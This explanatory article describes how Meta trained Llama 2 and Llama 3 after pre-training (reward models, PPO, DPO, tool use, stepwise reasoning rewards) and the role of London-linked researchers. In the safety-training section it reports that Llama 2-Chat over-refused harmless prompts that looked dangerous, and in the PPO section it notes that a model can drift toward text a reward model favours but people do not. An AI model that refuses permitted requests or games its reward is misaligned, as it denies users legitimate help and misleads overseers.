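# How researchers at Meta's London AI lab contributed to the post-training of Llama 2 and Llama 3

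## The London researchers and the training of Llama 2

Llama 2 and Llama 3 are large language models from Meta. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3 in two batches, in April and July 2024. It published the weights of both, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so that outside developers could run and adapt the models themselves. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion weights and the largest Llama 3 has 405 billion. Both models are outdated by late 2026, but Meta described their training at length, and several researchers with ties to London worked on it.

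FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) is Meta's research lab, with offices in several cities, including London. GenAI was the product organisation that took over the Llama models, and the Llama 2 paper lists it as the authors' only affiliation.

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text, about 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not behave like an assistant. Post-training is all the training that follows. Its simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mostly compare answers instead of writing them. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers, and then train the language model to produce answers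 that score highly.

Developers can do that last step in several ways. With rejection sampling, the model writes several answers to one prompt and the developers keep the highest-scoring one, here for further fine-tuning. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose in 2023, repeatedly updates the model using the scores of new answers it generates. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of a better and a worse answer, without a scoring loop.

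### Names without cities

London's contribution is hard to work out because Meta's technical report on the later models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), lists several hundred people without giving their roles, labs or cities. It divides them into "core contributors", who worked on the project for at least two thirds of its duration, and "contributors", who worked on it for at least a fifth. Both lists are alphabetical by first name. Roberta Raileanu, for instance, is listed as a core contributor, and Raileanu's CV adds a London office address and the title of tool use lead.

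*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail. It sorts its 68 authors into four groups, two of them for leadership, but it also leaves out their cities. Those have to come from CVs, interviews and the affiliations on older papers, none of which is ideal. A CV is a person's own account of their importance, and an old affiliation only shows where someone worked at the time of that paper.

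Thomas Scialom, who did much of the post-training work and was one of the Llama 2 paper's two corresponding authors, probably worked from Paris. A leading role on Llama therefore does not imply that a researcher was based in London, and even where Londoners belonged to the post-training team, its output was not the work of the London lab alone.

### From Galactica to Llama 2

The clearest London connection begins with Atlas ML, a London startup that Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor founded in 2018. It ran Papers with Code, a website that matched machine learning papers with their code and kept league tables of results. Meta bought the company in 2019, and the founders gradually moved from running the website to research. That led to Galactica, a language model for science, in November 2022.

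The team trained the model on a curated collection of scientific text, including chemical formulas and protein sequences, instead of an unfiltered crawl of the web. *Galactica* (2022), the paper on the model, reports a score of 68.2% on a test of LaTeX equations, against 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. The public demo, however, invented citations, drew heavy criticism and soon came down. Taylor later told the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, that the team had raised the demo's temperature to 0.7. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random, which improved the demo's prose but made its citations worse.

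Nine people wrote the Galactica paper, and eight of them went on to work on both Llama 2 and Llama 3. The ninth, Elvis Saravia, isn't on either model's author list.

| Galactica author | Place in the Llama 2 paper | Place in the Llama 3 report |
|---|---|---|
| Ross Taylor | Core contributor | Core contributor |
| Marcin Kardas | Core contributor | Core contributor |
| Guillem Cucurull | Science and engineering leadership | Core contributor |
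| Thomas Scialom | Science and engineering leadership | Core contributor |
| Anthony Hartshorn | Core contributor | Core contributor |
| Andrew Poulton | Core contributor | Contributor |
| Viktor Kerkez | Contributor | Core contributor |
| Robert Stojnic | Technical and management leadership | Core contributor |

Three of the 13 people in Llama 2's two leadership groups had co-written the Galactica paper. Stojnic and Taylor have a documented connection to London through their company. It is plausible that Kardas, Cucurull, Hartshorn, Poulton and Kerkez were also based in London, since Galactica grew out of that company, but the Llama papers do not confirm this.

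In the interview, Taylor told Lambert that Stojnic managed the post-training team at first, that Scialom did a lot of the work, and that Rui Hou did much of it more recently. This fits the Llama 2 paper, which lists Stojnic under management and Scialom under science. Taylor worked on reasoning and agents, which are models that carry out longer tasks in several steps, so the best public source on the post-training team was describing work done mostly by other people.

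### How Meta turned Llama 2 into a chat model

The chat version, Llama 2-Chat, began with supervised fine-tuning. The team started with public instruction data, but found that a smaller set of careful examples worked better and set aside millions of third-party examples. It stopped after its annotators had written 27,540 examples. More seemed unnecessary, partly because, in a check of 180, the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with those the annotators had written. Touvron and colleagues concluded that human effort would be more useful for comparing answers than for writing them.

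For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt and saw two answers from different variants of the model. The annotator picked one and graded the preference on four levels, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Annotators followed separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety, because detailed instructions for making a bomb might be narrowly helpful but are plainly unsafe. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons this way, about 50 for every supervised example.

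The comparisons arrived in weekly batches because each new round needed fresh comparisons of the newest model's answers. A reward model learns to judge the kinds of answers it has seen, so its scores become unreliable as the chat model improves and its answers change.

Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, since a single model would have had to learn two goals that sometimes conflict. Each started as a copy of the chat model, with the part that predicts the next token swapped for one that outputs a single number. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, was

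$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) - m\big)$$

where $r$ is the score, $x$ the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The margin $m$ depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the winner. Suppose the chosen answer scores 2 points higher. Without a margin the loss is about 0.13. With a margin of 1 it is about 0.31, so the model has to push the two scores further apart when the annotator saw a big difference.

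On Meta's own test sets, the helpfulness model agreed with the annotators about which of two answers was better 63.2% of the time, and the safety model 64.5%. These figures are not far above the 50% that guessing would give, but many of the pairs were close calls. Where annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, the figures were 80.7% and 94.3%. GPT-4, used as a judge without special training, agreed with them 58.6% and 58.1% of the time on the two full test sets.

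Using the reward models, Meta produced five RLHF versions of the chat model. Through version 4, it used only rejection sampling. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated candidate answers, and the smaller models were trained on the best of them. Version 3 was trained only on samples from version 2 and became worse at some things, such as writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best answers from all earlier rounds and reported that this fixed the problem, but published no figures.

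After version 4 the team added PPO on top of rejection sampling. The algorithm maximised

$$R(g \mid p) = \tilde{R}_c(g \mid p) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(g \mid p) \,\|\, \pi_0(g \mid p)\big)$$

for an answer $g$ to a prompt $p$. The first term is a rescaled score from one of the two reward models. If the team had tagged the prompt as risky, or if the safety score fell below 0.15, the safety score counted. Otherwise the helpfulness score did. The second term measures how far the model $\pi_\theta$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Without such a penalty a model can drift into odd text that the reward model happens to like and people do not. For the 70-billion-parameter model $\beta$ was 0.005. Each PPO iteration on that model took about 330 seconds and a run lasted 200 to 400 iterations, so between 18 and 37 hours in all.

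Safety training went through the same stages, but the team also put a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before risky prompts, collected the answers, and trained the model to give those answers without the line. It kept a new answer only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the original. In a separate experiment, more safety data made the model much safer while its average helpfulness score held steady, but the model also refused more harmless requests. These refusals stayed rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but were far more common on 210 harmless prompts that the team had written to look dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

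### Was reinforcement learning a dead end?

In 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, many senior people at Meta were sceptical of reinforcement learning. Taylor told Lambert that they considered it "a dead end", believed even DeepMind was moving away from it, and thought Meta should just do supervised fine-tuning.

The Galactica veterans disagreed because of their experience with that model. Taylor described them as "quite scarred by hallucinations". Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers whether or not it has the knowledge behind them. The team wanted to reward a model for recognising the limits of its knowledge, and they thought reinforcement learning could do this.

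Taylor was on the winning side and speaking in hindsight, but the Llama 2 paper supports the outline of the story. Touvron and colleagues write that many of them initially preferred supervised annotation because it gives a denser signal, and that reinforcement learning seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers. They came to see reinforcement learning as highly effective for its cost. They argue that annotators vary widely in writing skill, so a model that imitates them learns the bad answers too and cannot get much beyond the best writer among them. They add that people are more consistent when comparing answers, and can recognise an answer better than any they could have written.

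Llama 2-Chat's scores rose over successive versions, and from version 3 onwards it beat ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety, with Meta's own reward models as judges. Those reward models might favour a model trained on their scores, so the team also used GPT-4 as a judge, and the final version still won in over 60% of cases. The lead was smaller with human raters, who preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to ChatGPT on 36% of roughly 4,000 prompts, called 31.5% a tie and preferred ChatGPT on the remaining 32.5%. None of those prompts were about coding or reasoning.

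Taylor regards the Galactica team's position as "fairly vindicated". That seems right for helpfulness and safety, with two reservations. First, the paper doesn't include the comparison sceptics would have wanted, in which supervised fine-tuning gets the same budget and number of annotators as RLHF. Second, most of the RLHF versions used no PPO, only fine-tuning on the model's own best answers. Taylor reasonably counts this as a form of reinforcement learning, but a sceptic could call it supervised fine-tuning with better data. The paper most strongly supports learning from comparisons, whatever one calls the algorithm.

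The evidence is thinner on hallucination, the team's original worry. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 50.18% for the raw 70-billion-parameter model to 64.14% for the chat version, while ChatGPT scored 78.46%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of supervised fine-tuning, and the paper lists a tendency to hallucinate among the model's limitations.

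### What RLHF does to variety

Training towards a single score might also make a model repetitive. The Llama 2 team tested this with ten creative and ten factual prompts, sampling 25 answers to each at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 and measuring how much the answers overlapped. After RLHF, answers to creative prompts kept more of their variety than answers to factual prompts, which became nearly identical even at high temperatures, as one would want for a question about a capital city.

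A group at FAIR researched the broader question. Robert Kirk, an intern whom Raileanu mentored in 2022, worked on fine-tuning language models with reinforcement learning and with supervised learning. Kirk, Raileanu and five colleagues presented a study of RLHF's effect on generalisation and diversity at a workshop in 2023, and a version of it appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. Generalisation is how well a model copes with inputs unlike those it trained on, and diversity is how much its answers vary. A model can do well on one and poorly on the other. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the field, credits RLHF models with impressive generalisation to new prompts but notes their low entropy, meaning they concentrate probability on a few likely answers.

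*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), on the loss of variety under a newer kind of reinforcement learning, still cites the study. But the study's link to Llama 2 is weak. None of its seven authors is among the 68 on the Llama 2 paper, though Eric Hambro, one of the seven, had co-written the paper on the first Llama, and Raileanu later joined Llama 3. The study is good evidence that people around the London office were studying the question that divided the product team, but it does not show that their answer shaped Llama 2.

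### The simpler recipe of Llama 3

For Llama 3, Meta kept the cycle of comparing and retraining but dropped PPO. Each of the six rounds began with training a reward model on human preferences. Annotators could now also edit the winning answer, so some prompts had three ranked answers instead of two. The latest chat model then wrote typically 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and the reward model selected the best. The selected answers went into the supervised fine-tuning data, along with synthetic examples and a small amount of human-curated material. Models now produced most of this data, whereas in 2023 annotators had written the examples by hand.

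DPO came last in each round. Its loss for a pair of answers is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

This loss has the same form as the reward model's, but the score is now the language model's own probability for an answer, relative to a frozen reference copy $\pi_{ref}$, so this step needs no separate reward model. Llama 3 used a $\beta$ of 0.1. To keep training stable, the team left formatting tokens out of the loss, because they occur in both answers and training would otherwise push their probability up and down at once. It also added a small term that stops the chosen answer from losing probability.

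*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* justifies the switch with Meta's tests, in which DPO needed less compute than PPO on large models and performed better, especially at following precise instructions. Taylor gave Lambert a more practical explanation of such choices. PPO has to hold several models in memory at once, which is difficult when one of them has 405 billion parameters, and the choice also depends on which method the researcher in charge prefers.

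## Tool use, from Toolformer to Llama 3

Tool use is the part of Llama 3's post-training with the clearest link to London. A language model cannot look up today's news and often gets long sums wrong, but it can write a tool call, a short piece of text that makes another program do the job. The model then continues from text that includes the program's output. Raileanu, who led tool use for Llama 3, had already co-written a well-known early paper on the subject.

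In *Toolformer* (2023), Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues trained a model to call tools with very little help from human annotators. It is unclear how much of the work happened in London. Seven of the eight authors gave only "Meta AI Research" as their affiliation, and Roberto Dessì gave Universitat Pompeu Fabra, in Barcelona. Scialom, the last author, was probably in Paris. Only two of the eight, Raileanu and Scialom, appear on the Llama 3 contributor lists. Eric Hambro, who joined as a ninth author for the conference version, appears in the Llama 3 acknowledgements.

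Raileanu and Scialom also worked on *Augmented Language Models* (2023), a survey from the same month. Its first author, Grégoire Mialon, became a core contributor to Llama 3 too.

### Training a model on its own tool calls

To learn tool use, a model needs examples of text with tool calls in the right places. Paying people to write them is expensive, and people may not know which calls would help a model. Schick's team had the model write the calls itself and kept the ones that helped.

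The team started with ordinary web pages and GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. For each tool, the team gave GPT-J a few examples and asked it to insert calls to that tool into a passage. For example, GPT-J might insert a question about the length of the Nile just before the passage states it. The team then ran every call and recorded the result.

Most of these calls were useless, so the next step was a filter. The team measured how well GPT-J predicted the words that came after each call, using the loss

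$$L_i(\mathbf{z}) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i} \log p_M(x_j \mid \mathbf{z}, x_{1:j-1})$$

Here $i$ is the position of the call, $x_j$ is a token of the original passage, $p_M$ is the probability the model gives that token, and $\mathbf{z}$ is any extra text placed in front of the passage. A lower loss means a better prediction. The weights $w$ fall from one third for the next token to zero for the sixth, so a call has to improve predictions within the next five tokens.

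The team kept a call $c_i$ with result $r_i$ only if

$$\min\big(L_i(\varepsilon),\, L_i(e(c_i, \varepsilon))\big) - L_i(e(c_i, r_i)) \geq \tau_f$$

where $e$ writes the call out as text, $\varepsilon$ stands for nothing, and $\tau_f$ is a threshold that the team set for each tool. The first term is the better of two losses, one without any call and one with the call but no result. Including the second matters because a question can give away part of its answer. "In which state is Scranton?" already suggests that the name of a state comes next, even if nobody answers it.

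Suppose a calculator call for 300/1250 is placed before "24" in the sentence "The ferry carried 1,250 passengers, of whom 300, or 24%, were children". GPT-J's probabilities for "24" in this example are invented: 2% with no call, 3% with the call alone and 90% with the call and its result, 0.24. Assume the later tokens are equally easy to predict in all three cases, so their losses cancel out. With a weight of one third, the losses for "24" are about 1.30, 1.17 and 0.04. The gain is 1.17 − 0.04 = 1.13, so the call would be kept at a threshold of 1 but discarded at a threshold of 2.

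A filtering threshold of 0.5 left the team with 3,680 examples of calculator use, and a threshold of 2.0 left 138. Even 3,680 is a poor yield from more than a million documents. The filter also made mistakes. One web page contained the phrase "catch this fast train to success", and GPT-J searched Wikipedia for "Fast train success". The search returned an irrelevant passage about a Canadian hit single, but the passage still lowered the loss by 0.92.

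Finally, the team fine-tuned GPT-J on the passages that included the remaining calls. When the finished model, Toolformer, writes a call, the software pauses generation, runs the tool, inserts the result and resumes generation.

### What Toolformer could do

Toolformer had five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a second language model that answered factual questions. The calculator helped most clearly. On three sets of maths word problems, ASDiv, SVAMP and MAWPS, Toolformer scored 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0%. The original GPT-3, which was about 25 times larger but had no training in following instructions, scored 14.0%, 10.0% and 19.8%. With its tool calls switched off, Toolformer scored 14.8%, 6.3% and 15.0%, so most of the gain came from the calculator.

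Other results were mixed. Toolformer beat GPT-3 at completing statements of fact, by 53.5% to 39.8% on the T-REx test, but lost to it on all three sets of general knowledge questions, where Toolformer relied on Wikipedia search. Schick and colleagues blamed the simple search engine and the model's inability to try a second query. With the translation tool, Toolformer did not reliably outperform plain GPT-J.

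Toolformer's decisions about when to use a tool came partly from a rule its developers added, though the paper presents the model as deciding for itself. Training had taught the underlying model, GPT-J, to write useful calls, but during testing the team also made it start a call whenever the opening marker was among its ten most likely next tokens, even if it wasn't the most likely. Without this rule, the model called a tool on only 8.5% of the questions in the WebQuestions test and scored 19.3%, barely better than its 18.9% with no tools. With the rule, it called a tool on every question and scored 26.3%.

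Toolformer also could not chain tools, for example by looking up two numbers and then dividing one by the other. The team had generated the calls for each tool separately, so the training data contained no examples of chaining.

### A short test in Llama 2

Five months later, Touvron and colleagues at Meta gave Llama 2-Chat a calculator and tested it on the same maths problems. It scored 67.1%, 69.2% and 82.4%, far above Toolformer, although nobody had trained it to use tools. Their paper also includes a conversation in which the model reads descriptions of several tools and then uses them in sequence, and they conclude that tool use can "spontaneously emerge" from training a model to be a good assistant.

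The scores are weak evidence for this. Llama 2-Chat was newer than GPT-J and had far more training, so it might have solved many of the problems without the calculator, and the paper does not report its scores without one. The sequence of tools is more interesting because Toolformer could not have produced it, but it is a single example.

A model can only use an unfamiliar tool if it can follow the instructions that come with it. In July 2024, Scialom told the AI podcast Latent Space that Toolformer's future was limited without a model that follows instructions well, and that this was a reason to build Llama 2 and then Llama 3.

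### How Meta taught Llama 3 to use tools

The first Llama 3 models, which Meta released in April 2024, did not support tools, but the chat versions it released in July did. Meta trained these to use three core tools: Brave Search for recent or obscure information, a Python interpreter for calculations and uploaded files, and Wolfram Alpha, a service that answers questions in maths and science. Developers can switch each one on or off in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

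Training began with synthetic data. For single-step examples, an earlier version of Llama 3 wrote questions that needed a tool, such as ones about events after its training data ended. It then wrote a suitable call, the software ran it, and the model answered the question from the output. The team removed about 30% of these examples because the call would not run or the format was wrong. For multi-step examples, the model wrote requests that needed at least two calls and solved them by alternating between reasoning and calls. These examples contained chains of calls, which Toolformer had lacked.

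Human annotators then judged the model's work one message at a time, instead of comparing two complete answers as they normally would. An answer that involves tools has several parts, and a good search query can come before a bad reading of the results. Annotators chose the better of two candidate messages, or edited one if both had major problems, and the conversation continued from the message they had chosen or corrected. They could not change what the tools returned. Because the model had already learned the basics from synthetic data, it needed fewer corrections, and the team could move the annotators from single questions to longer conversations and then to data analysis.

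The team left out rejection sampling, a standard part of Llama 3's post-training, because it did not improve results on tool benchmarks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not explain the lack of improvement.

The model also had to learn when not to use tools. By mid-2024, Meta was training it on easy questions with direct answers, even though the system prompt said that tools were available. Some of these questions came from WebQuestions, TriviaQA and MAWPS, three of the datasets on which Schick's team had tested Toolformer in early 2023 to show that a model needed tools.

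### Tools the model has never seen

Developers also want a model to work with their own software, which cannot have been in its training data. In zero-shot tool use, or function calling, the model reads a description of a new tool in its prompt and has to write a correct call. Training for this requires many different tools, since a model trained on only a few may memorise them.

Dheeraj Mekala, an intern whom Raileanu mentored at FAIR, worked on this problem. *TOOLVERIFIER* (Mekala, Weston and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that splits a tool call into two decisions: which tool to use and what to enter into it. Three of the paper's seven authors, Raileanu, Maria Lomeli and Jane Dwivedi-Yu, had also worked on Toolformer.

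The team wrote eight tools by hand and had the first Llama model invent more, including near-duplicates that were easy to confuse. The final set had 173 imaginary tools. They needed only names and descriptions, because the model was learning to choose tools, not run them. The team then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 555 examples.

The fine-tuned model first selects its top two tools for a request. For a request to find a dealer within ten miles that sells a particular car, these might be a tool that lists dealers by price range and one that lists them by model and distance. Llama 2-Chat writes a question about the difference between the tools, answers it from the request, and adds the answer to the prompt. The fine-tuned model then makes its final choice. A similar check compares two candidate values for each entry in the tool call.

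On 17 real tools that were absent from the training data, the method produced a correct call 89.5% of the time, against 81.4% without the checks. The 22% improvement over prompting with examples cited in the abstract matches the gap to a baseline that scored 67.6%. The best prompting baseline scored 76.4%, so a fairer figure is 13 points. The contrastive question seems to matter. On weather requests, the full check chose the right tool 91% of the time, compared with only 70% when the team simply asked Llama 2-Chat to pick between the final two candidates.

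Llama 3 did not adopt this method. Its technical report cites Mekala and colleagues only for the difficulty of generating diverse functions and requests. Instead of inventing tools, Meta collected real functions from the Stack, a large collection of public code, along with calls to them. It removed functions that would not run or had no documentation, and had Llama 3 write a plain English request to match each call. Some examples put one call inside another, and others made several independent calls at once. For longer conversations, one copy of Llama 3 invented a service, another made requests and another called the service.

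Using real code addressed the variety problem more directly than asking a model to imagine tools, because programmers had already written the functions for their own purposes. The problem remained, and *GenTool* (2025) later tackled it with simulated training data.

### How well it worked

Meta tested the largest Llama 3 on four benchmarks of zero-shot tool use. The scores are percentages from July 2024.

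| Benchmark | Llama 3 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexus | 58.7 | 56.1 | 45.7 |
| API-Bank | 92.3 | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| API-Bench | 35.3 | 41.4 | 60.0 |
| Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 88.5 | 80.5 | 90.2 |

Llama 3 was competitive with the best closed models on three of the four benchmarks. Its small lead over GPT-4o on Nexus is within the margin of error, as are the differences on API-Bank. On API-Bench it scored 25 points below Claude. Meta reports this result in its table but does not discuss it in the text below.

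These benchmarks mostly reflect the training on unfamiliar functions. To test the core tools, Meta had people compare Llama 3 with GPT-4o on 2,000 prompts that involved running code, drawing plots or working with uploaded files. Llama 3 won clearly on plots and on code that produced only text, but lost on file uploads, even though Meta had collected training examples for a dozen file types. Neither the benchmarks nor the human comparison focused on Brave Search or Wolfram Alpha. Meta published no scores for a version of Llama 3 without the tool training, so it is hard to know how much of the performance came from the tool team's work and how much from the strength of the underlying model.

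### What carried over from Toolformer

The Llama 3 report cites Toolformer mainly to contrast their training methods. Toolformer learned from its own predictions, whereas Llama 3's tool training relied on human annotations and preferences. Llama 3 did not use Toolformer's most original idea, the self-supervised filter. Its own automatic filter removed calls that failed to run, and annotators judged whether calls were useful.

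Meta gives no reason for this, but Toolformer's filter would have been a poor fit. It tests whether a tool's output makes the next few words of an existing passage easier to predict. When a user asks an assistant to analyse a spreadsheet, no such passage exists, and the value of the first tool call may only become clear several steps later.

Llama 3 did keep Toolformer's broader aim of a general model that calls tools when it needs them, and the practice of having a model write its own examples from a few demonstrations and then running the calls. Neither was unique to Toolformer by 2024. Raileanu and Scialom worked on both projects, and Raileanu probably had a real influence on the tool work, given her stated role. But the Llama 3 report does not say who designed which part, and other contributors brought their own experience. Shishir Patil and Tianjun Zhang had co-written Gorilla, the tool-use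 paper that introduced API-Bench, and Bhargavi Paranjape was the first author of ART, a method for combining reasoning with tools.

In 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly trained tool use with reinforcement learning on whole tasks. The model makes a series of calls, and its reward depends on the final result, such as whether its code passes the tests. An automatic check again determines which calls were worth making, as in Toolformer, but it now evaluates the finished task instead of the next five tokens.

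## Reasoning and safety training in Llama 3

A program can easily check a model's answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with the known answer, and Meta built much of Llama 3's reasoning training on such checks. Ross Taylor, who had worked on Galactica, says he led this work, and Lambert introduced him as the former head of Meta's reasoning team. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't list contributors' roles, so it can't confirm that he led the work.

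### From a maths problem to a training example

Meta was short of good problems, which become scarcer as they get harder, and of chains of thought, the written steps that show a model how to reach an answer. Most problems come without them. To get more problems, the team turned mathematical text from the pre-training data into questions and answers. It also drew up a taxonomy of mathematical skills, identified those the model did badly on, and asked people to write questions on them.

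Llama 3 itself wrote several worked solutions to each problem, and the team kept those that ended in the right answer. The model also judged whether each solution was valid. Filtering matters because a model can't improve much by training on its own unfiltered output. In its work on code, Meta found that training the largest Llama 3 on its own output did not help, and could make it worse, until the team added feedback from running the code.

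A right answer does not guarantee right working, however. Suppose a school buys 6 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 20. It has 72 − 20 = 52 left. A model might instead write:

- 6 × 12 = 62
- 62 − 20 = 52

The first result is 10 too low and the second is 10 too high, so the errors cancel. If only the final answer were checked, this solution would be kept and the model would train on two false sums. Checking each step would rule it out at the first line.

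### How to score a step

To catch such cases, Meta trained outcome and stepwise reward models. An outcome reward model estimates whether a solution will end in the right answer, while a stepwise reward model rates each step. Training a stepwise model requires examples of good and bad steps, and paying people to label them is expensive.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, described a way to label steps automatically. A model starts from the step in question and finishes the solution several times. The step's score is the share of these attempts that reach the right answer:

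$$y_{s_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(a_j = a^*)$$

Here $s_i$ is the step, $N$ is the number of attempts, $a_j$ is the answer from attempt $j$, and $a^*$ is the right answer. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if $a_j$ matches $a^*$ and 0 otherwise.

The pencil example can be scored with invented counts. If 7 of 8 attempts starting from "6 × 12 = 72" reach 52, that step scores 0.875. In most attempts starting from "6 × 12 = 62", the subtraction is correct and the answer is 42. If one of the 8 contains the second mistake and reaches 52, the false step scores 0.125.

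A simpler rule counts a step as good if any attempt succeeds, and this rule would pass the false step. Wang and colleagues used it for training anyway because it was easier to implement, and it worked. When they rewarded Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, for each step during PPO, its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. Rewarding only the whole solution raised the score to 81.8%.

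Meta does not explain how it labelled its own steps. It cites two earlier papers on such reward models, and *Math-Shepherd* is probably one of them.

For harder problems, Meta used Monte Carlo tree search, since a model can write many complete solutions to a hard problem without getting one right. The model proposes several possible next steps, each starting a new branch, and the stepwise reward model scores them. The search mostly extends the promising branches but occasionally tries one it has explored less. If a step is wrong, only the work that follows it is wasted.

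The team also had Llama 3 combine written reasoning with Python code, and discarded solutions when running the code showed that the reasoning had failed. Python calculates 6 × 12 correctly, but running the code doesn't show whether multiplying was the right step. Finally, the team collected wrong solutions and prompted Llama 3 to correct them, to imitate a user who points out an error. Meta published no separate results for any of these methods, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most.

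### What Taylor's team wanted

Taylor told Lambert that the team's main direction was "integrating outcomes into reasoning". Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token, but a maths solution is judged by whether its answer is right, and one wrong token can ruin it. A developer can take outcomes into account during training, with an algorithm such as PPO, or while the model is answering, by searching through possible solutions. Both methods need a good estimate of how promising an unfinished solution is.

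To avoid relying on people for those estimates, the team explored ways to work backwards from final answers to scores for individual steps, which Taylor called "synthetic process reward". He said that tree search, which people think of as a way to find better answers, also produces the data for such a scoring model, a benefit he considered underrated. This fits Meta's description of the Llama 3 method well, though Taylor did not say which of the team's experiments went into the released models.

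Taylor had a good reason to invest in judging answers. Galactica normally solved about 48% of GSM8K problems, but with 100 attempts at each problem, it got at least one right answer for 98% of them. Taylor concluded that the model could already solve the problems, but unreliably. The 98% probably overstates its ability, because GSM8K answers are short numbers and a model with 100 attempts will sometimes reach the right one by luck or through errors that cancel out. Even so, the gap was large enough to make a reliable way of picking out correct answers valuable.

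Taylor had doubted that language models could be that judge, or be trusted with "marking their own homework", as he put it. He changed his mind after an experiment in which the team sampled solutions from a Llama 2 model and used them to train several outcome reward models, each starting from a different base model. Better base models produced better judges. Since the training samples were the same, Taylor reasoned that the ability to judge came mostly from the base model, and that self-checking would eventually work as models improved. He gave no figures, but the finding helps explain why Llama 3 checked its own solutions.

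### Two studies from Raileanu's group

Raileanu's group at FAIR was testing similar ideas on smaller models. Alex Havrilla, an intern from the Georgia Institute of Technology whom Raileanu mentored, was first author on two studies in early 2024.

The broader of the two papers, *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024), compared training methods on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. In the simplest method, expert iteration, the model writes 96 solutions to each training problem. The team keeps the distinct correct ones, fine-tunes the original model on them, and repeats with the improved model. This selection of solutions resembles the first filter in Llama 3's reasoning training. The team compared expert iteration with PPO and with return-conditioned training, in which a model learns from steps marked good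 or bad and must then produce good ones.

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K test problems that each model solved with a single answer, after starting from supervised fine-tuning.

| Training | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 41 | 48 |
| Expert iteration | 48 | 53 |
| PPO, rewarding the final answer | 44 | 51 |
| PPO, with an outcome reward model | 46 | 51 |
| Return-conditioned training | 45 | 51 |

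Expert iteration did slightly better overall. Without supervised fine-tuning, though, the larger model scored 41% on GSM8K with PPO and 40% with expert iteration. On SVAMP, an easier set of word problems, expert iteration led by 69% to 51%.

More detailed rewards did not help. PPO with a reward for each step that matched a reference solution scored 43% and 50%, slightly worse than PPO with a reward for the final answer alone. This seems to contradict *Math-Shepherd*, which scored each step by its continuations. Unlike matching a reference solution, that method does not penalize a model for finding another valid route. Havrilla and colleagues also tried step rewards from an outcome reward model, which is less accurate on unfinished solutions, but these made little difference.

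Expert iteration mostly made the models more likely to give solutions they could already find. The team measured how often at least one of 96 attempts at a problem was right. For the 13-billion-parameter model, this rose only from 84% after supervised fine-tuning to 88% after expert iteration. For the smaller model it rose from 72% to 80%, but stopping supervised fine-tuning halfway already gave 76%. Taylor had seen the same gap in Galactica between the solutions a model could find and those it usually gave. The team concluded that the models explored too little, and called better exploration fundamental to progress in reasoning. Its evidence came from small models, easy problems and training runs of about a day.

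The other study, *GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), was about repairing wrong solutions. A model that tries to correct itself has to know whether a solution is wrong and where the error is. Outcome reward models are good at judging whether a solution is wrong but too pessimistic to locate the error. For example, if the model that supplied the training data often fails at division, the reward model may give a division problem a low score before the solution has begun.

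The team therefore trained a stepwise version. They sampled 8 continuations from each step and labelled the step valid if any of them reached the right answer, so a weak model had to succeed only once. They also discarded continuations that ignored an earlier result. The false pencil sum could still pass this check, since a continuation from 62 to 52 uses the 62.

For the 13-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, the stepwise model classified 81% of steps correctly, compared with 73% for the outcome model. The "correct" labels came from the same 8-continuation rule, so these scores partly measure agreement with that rule. The outcome model did better on whole solutions, with 85% compared with 80%, and the team used both.

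It then trained a model to repair a solution either by rewriting it all or by continuing from the first faulty step. Each method fixed about 28% of the larger model's wrong answers, and together they could fix 41% because they often fixed different ones. Using the outcome reward model to choose between the draft and the two repairs raised accuracy from 53% to 65%. Perfect choices would have raised it to about 72%. Sampling three ordinary solutions and picking the best also helps, but on GSM8K the repairs beat this by up to 9 points.

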